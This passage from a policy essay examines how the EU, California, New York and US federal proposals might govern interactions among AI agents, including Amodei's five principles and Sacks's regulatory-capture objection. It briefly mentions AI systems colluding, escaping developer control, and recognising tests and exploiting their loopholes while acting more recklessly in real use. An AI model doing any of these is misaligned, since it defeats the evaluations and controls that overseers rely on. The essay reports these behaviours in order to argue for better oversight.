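The EU AI Act comes closest to covering interaction between AI systems, even though its definition of systemic risk starts from a single model's capabilities. The code of practice that helps providers comply lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies that could cause systemic risk. Providers that sign the code should therefore consider these tendencies, but they can do so by testing copies of their own model in-house, since neither the Act nor the code requires competitors to test their agents together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed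 the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in "a single incident" involving a frontier model. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's control, or carried out an act such as a cyberattack or theft without real human oversight. The component shortage could easily cost more than $1 billion, but it would result from thousands of lawful purchases. Before its own law took effect, New York amended it to largely match California's.

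California's reporting system has a feature in common with aviation's. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymous yearly summary of the incidents developers report. If two developers reported similar problems between AI agents, the office could notice the connection. But the office has much less experience of AI than NASA had of flying, and the law doesn't require developers to report near misses in general.

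American companies have also accepted some duties voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of which concern how a company manages itself.

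### Amodei's five principles

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of AI.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began developing a new model or using one internally. A federal agency or a licensed auditor would check their work and stage mock cyberattacks to see whether someone could steal the model. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that the government could block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next, according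 to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

None of the published duties would make companies study how their agents affect other companies' agents. But the speed limit does address the race between companies, because none loses ground if all have to wait. Acting alone, Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, as an experiment. It also delayed one stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A mandate of 60 to 90 days would be at least four times as long as Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait.

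Congress has passed none of this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, and that Democrats take control of both houses in January. They may pass a bill but still face a hostile White House. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would leave California and New York free to experiment with rules on interaction.

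### Would such rules favour the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use government power to protect the companies it claims to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while makers of small, specialised models could not.

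The arithmetic supports Sacks if a law treats all companies alike. A $5 million audit would cost 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and half for one that takes in $10 million. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, for whom the same audit would cost at most 1%. Bank surcharges go further by charging the largest banks the highest rate and their smaller competitors nothing.

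However, exemptions can leave some risks unregulated. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. The problem is worse when agents interact, because small deployers that are each exempt could still disrupt a market together. Lawmakers could address this by requiring large marketplaces and model providers to report on all the agents they serve, so that small firms wouldn't have to file reports themselves.

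Critics of the industry distrust Amodei for a different reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but doubts that AI companies should police themselves and observes that Anthropic is winning the race. This is a good argument for having someone other than the companies appoint the auditors and set their budgets. It does not show that the audits themselves are a bad idea, since a rule can help the company that proposes it and still reduce a danger to everyone else.

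Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of official approval. That is cheaper for careful small companies, which pay only if something goes wrong. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability "cannot do the job on its own". Sacks may have the stronger argument for a leak or a break-in, but not for the bed maker's loss.

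### Rules that outlive their reasons

Rules can keep bad advice in use after evidence has turned against it. For years, many organisations made staff change their passwords every few months, often because a standard or an auditor required it. In 2010, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied old passwords from more than 7,700 university accounts. They found that for 41% of the accounts, someone who knew an earlier password could work out the next one in about three seconds, because people made small, predictable changes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised against routine changes in 2017, but the payment card industry's security standard kept a 90-day rule for some systems long afterwards.

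The danger is greater for AI because the technology changes every few months. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A law can reduce the risk of entrenchment by naming the result it requires and leaving the method to a regulator who can revise it, or by expiring unless lawmakers renew it. The double-hull rule for tankers was useful despite being rigid, because ships last for decades and the physics of a collision doesn't change. A law that prescribed a particular filter for AI agents' messages would probably be out of date before courts had interpreted it.

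Duties to report failures stay useful longer than prescribed precautions, because they also cover new kinds of failure. The reports also provide evidence for better rules later. Pilots' reports, for example, led researchers to communication problems that the reporting form didn't list.

### Tests that nobody knows how to run

The most serious objection is that no reliable test yet exists for whole populations of agents, so a law that required companies to pass one would reward them for passing whichever test was easiest. Even tests of single models have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. An agent might act more recklessly in the real market than in the simulated one, like the banks that improved their ratios for one quarter.

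A weak test could be worse than none if customers and regulators took a pass as proof of safety. Defenders of early testing can reply that the 2009 bank test was also improvised, in about ten weeks, and did a lot of good. The comparison is only partly fair, because bank examiners had decades of records on how borrowers default in recessions, and no comparable records exist for AI agents.

The Bank of England's approach avoids much of this difficulty by making participation the goal. A law could require the main model providers and marketplaces to supply agents and data for a yearly joint exercise, without setting a pass mark. Providers would object to revealing how their agents work, but they could run the agents on their own computers and send only the decisions. If, over several years, researchers correctly forecast both the exercise results and later disturbances in real markets, lawmakers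 would have grounds to set a pass mark. If the forecasts failed, researchers would learn which of their ideas were wrong, though the companies would have spent some money on computing.
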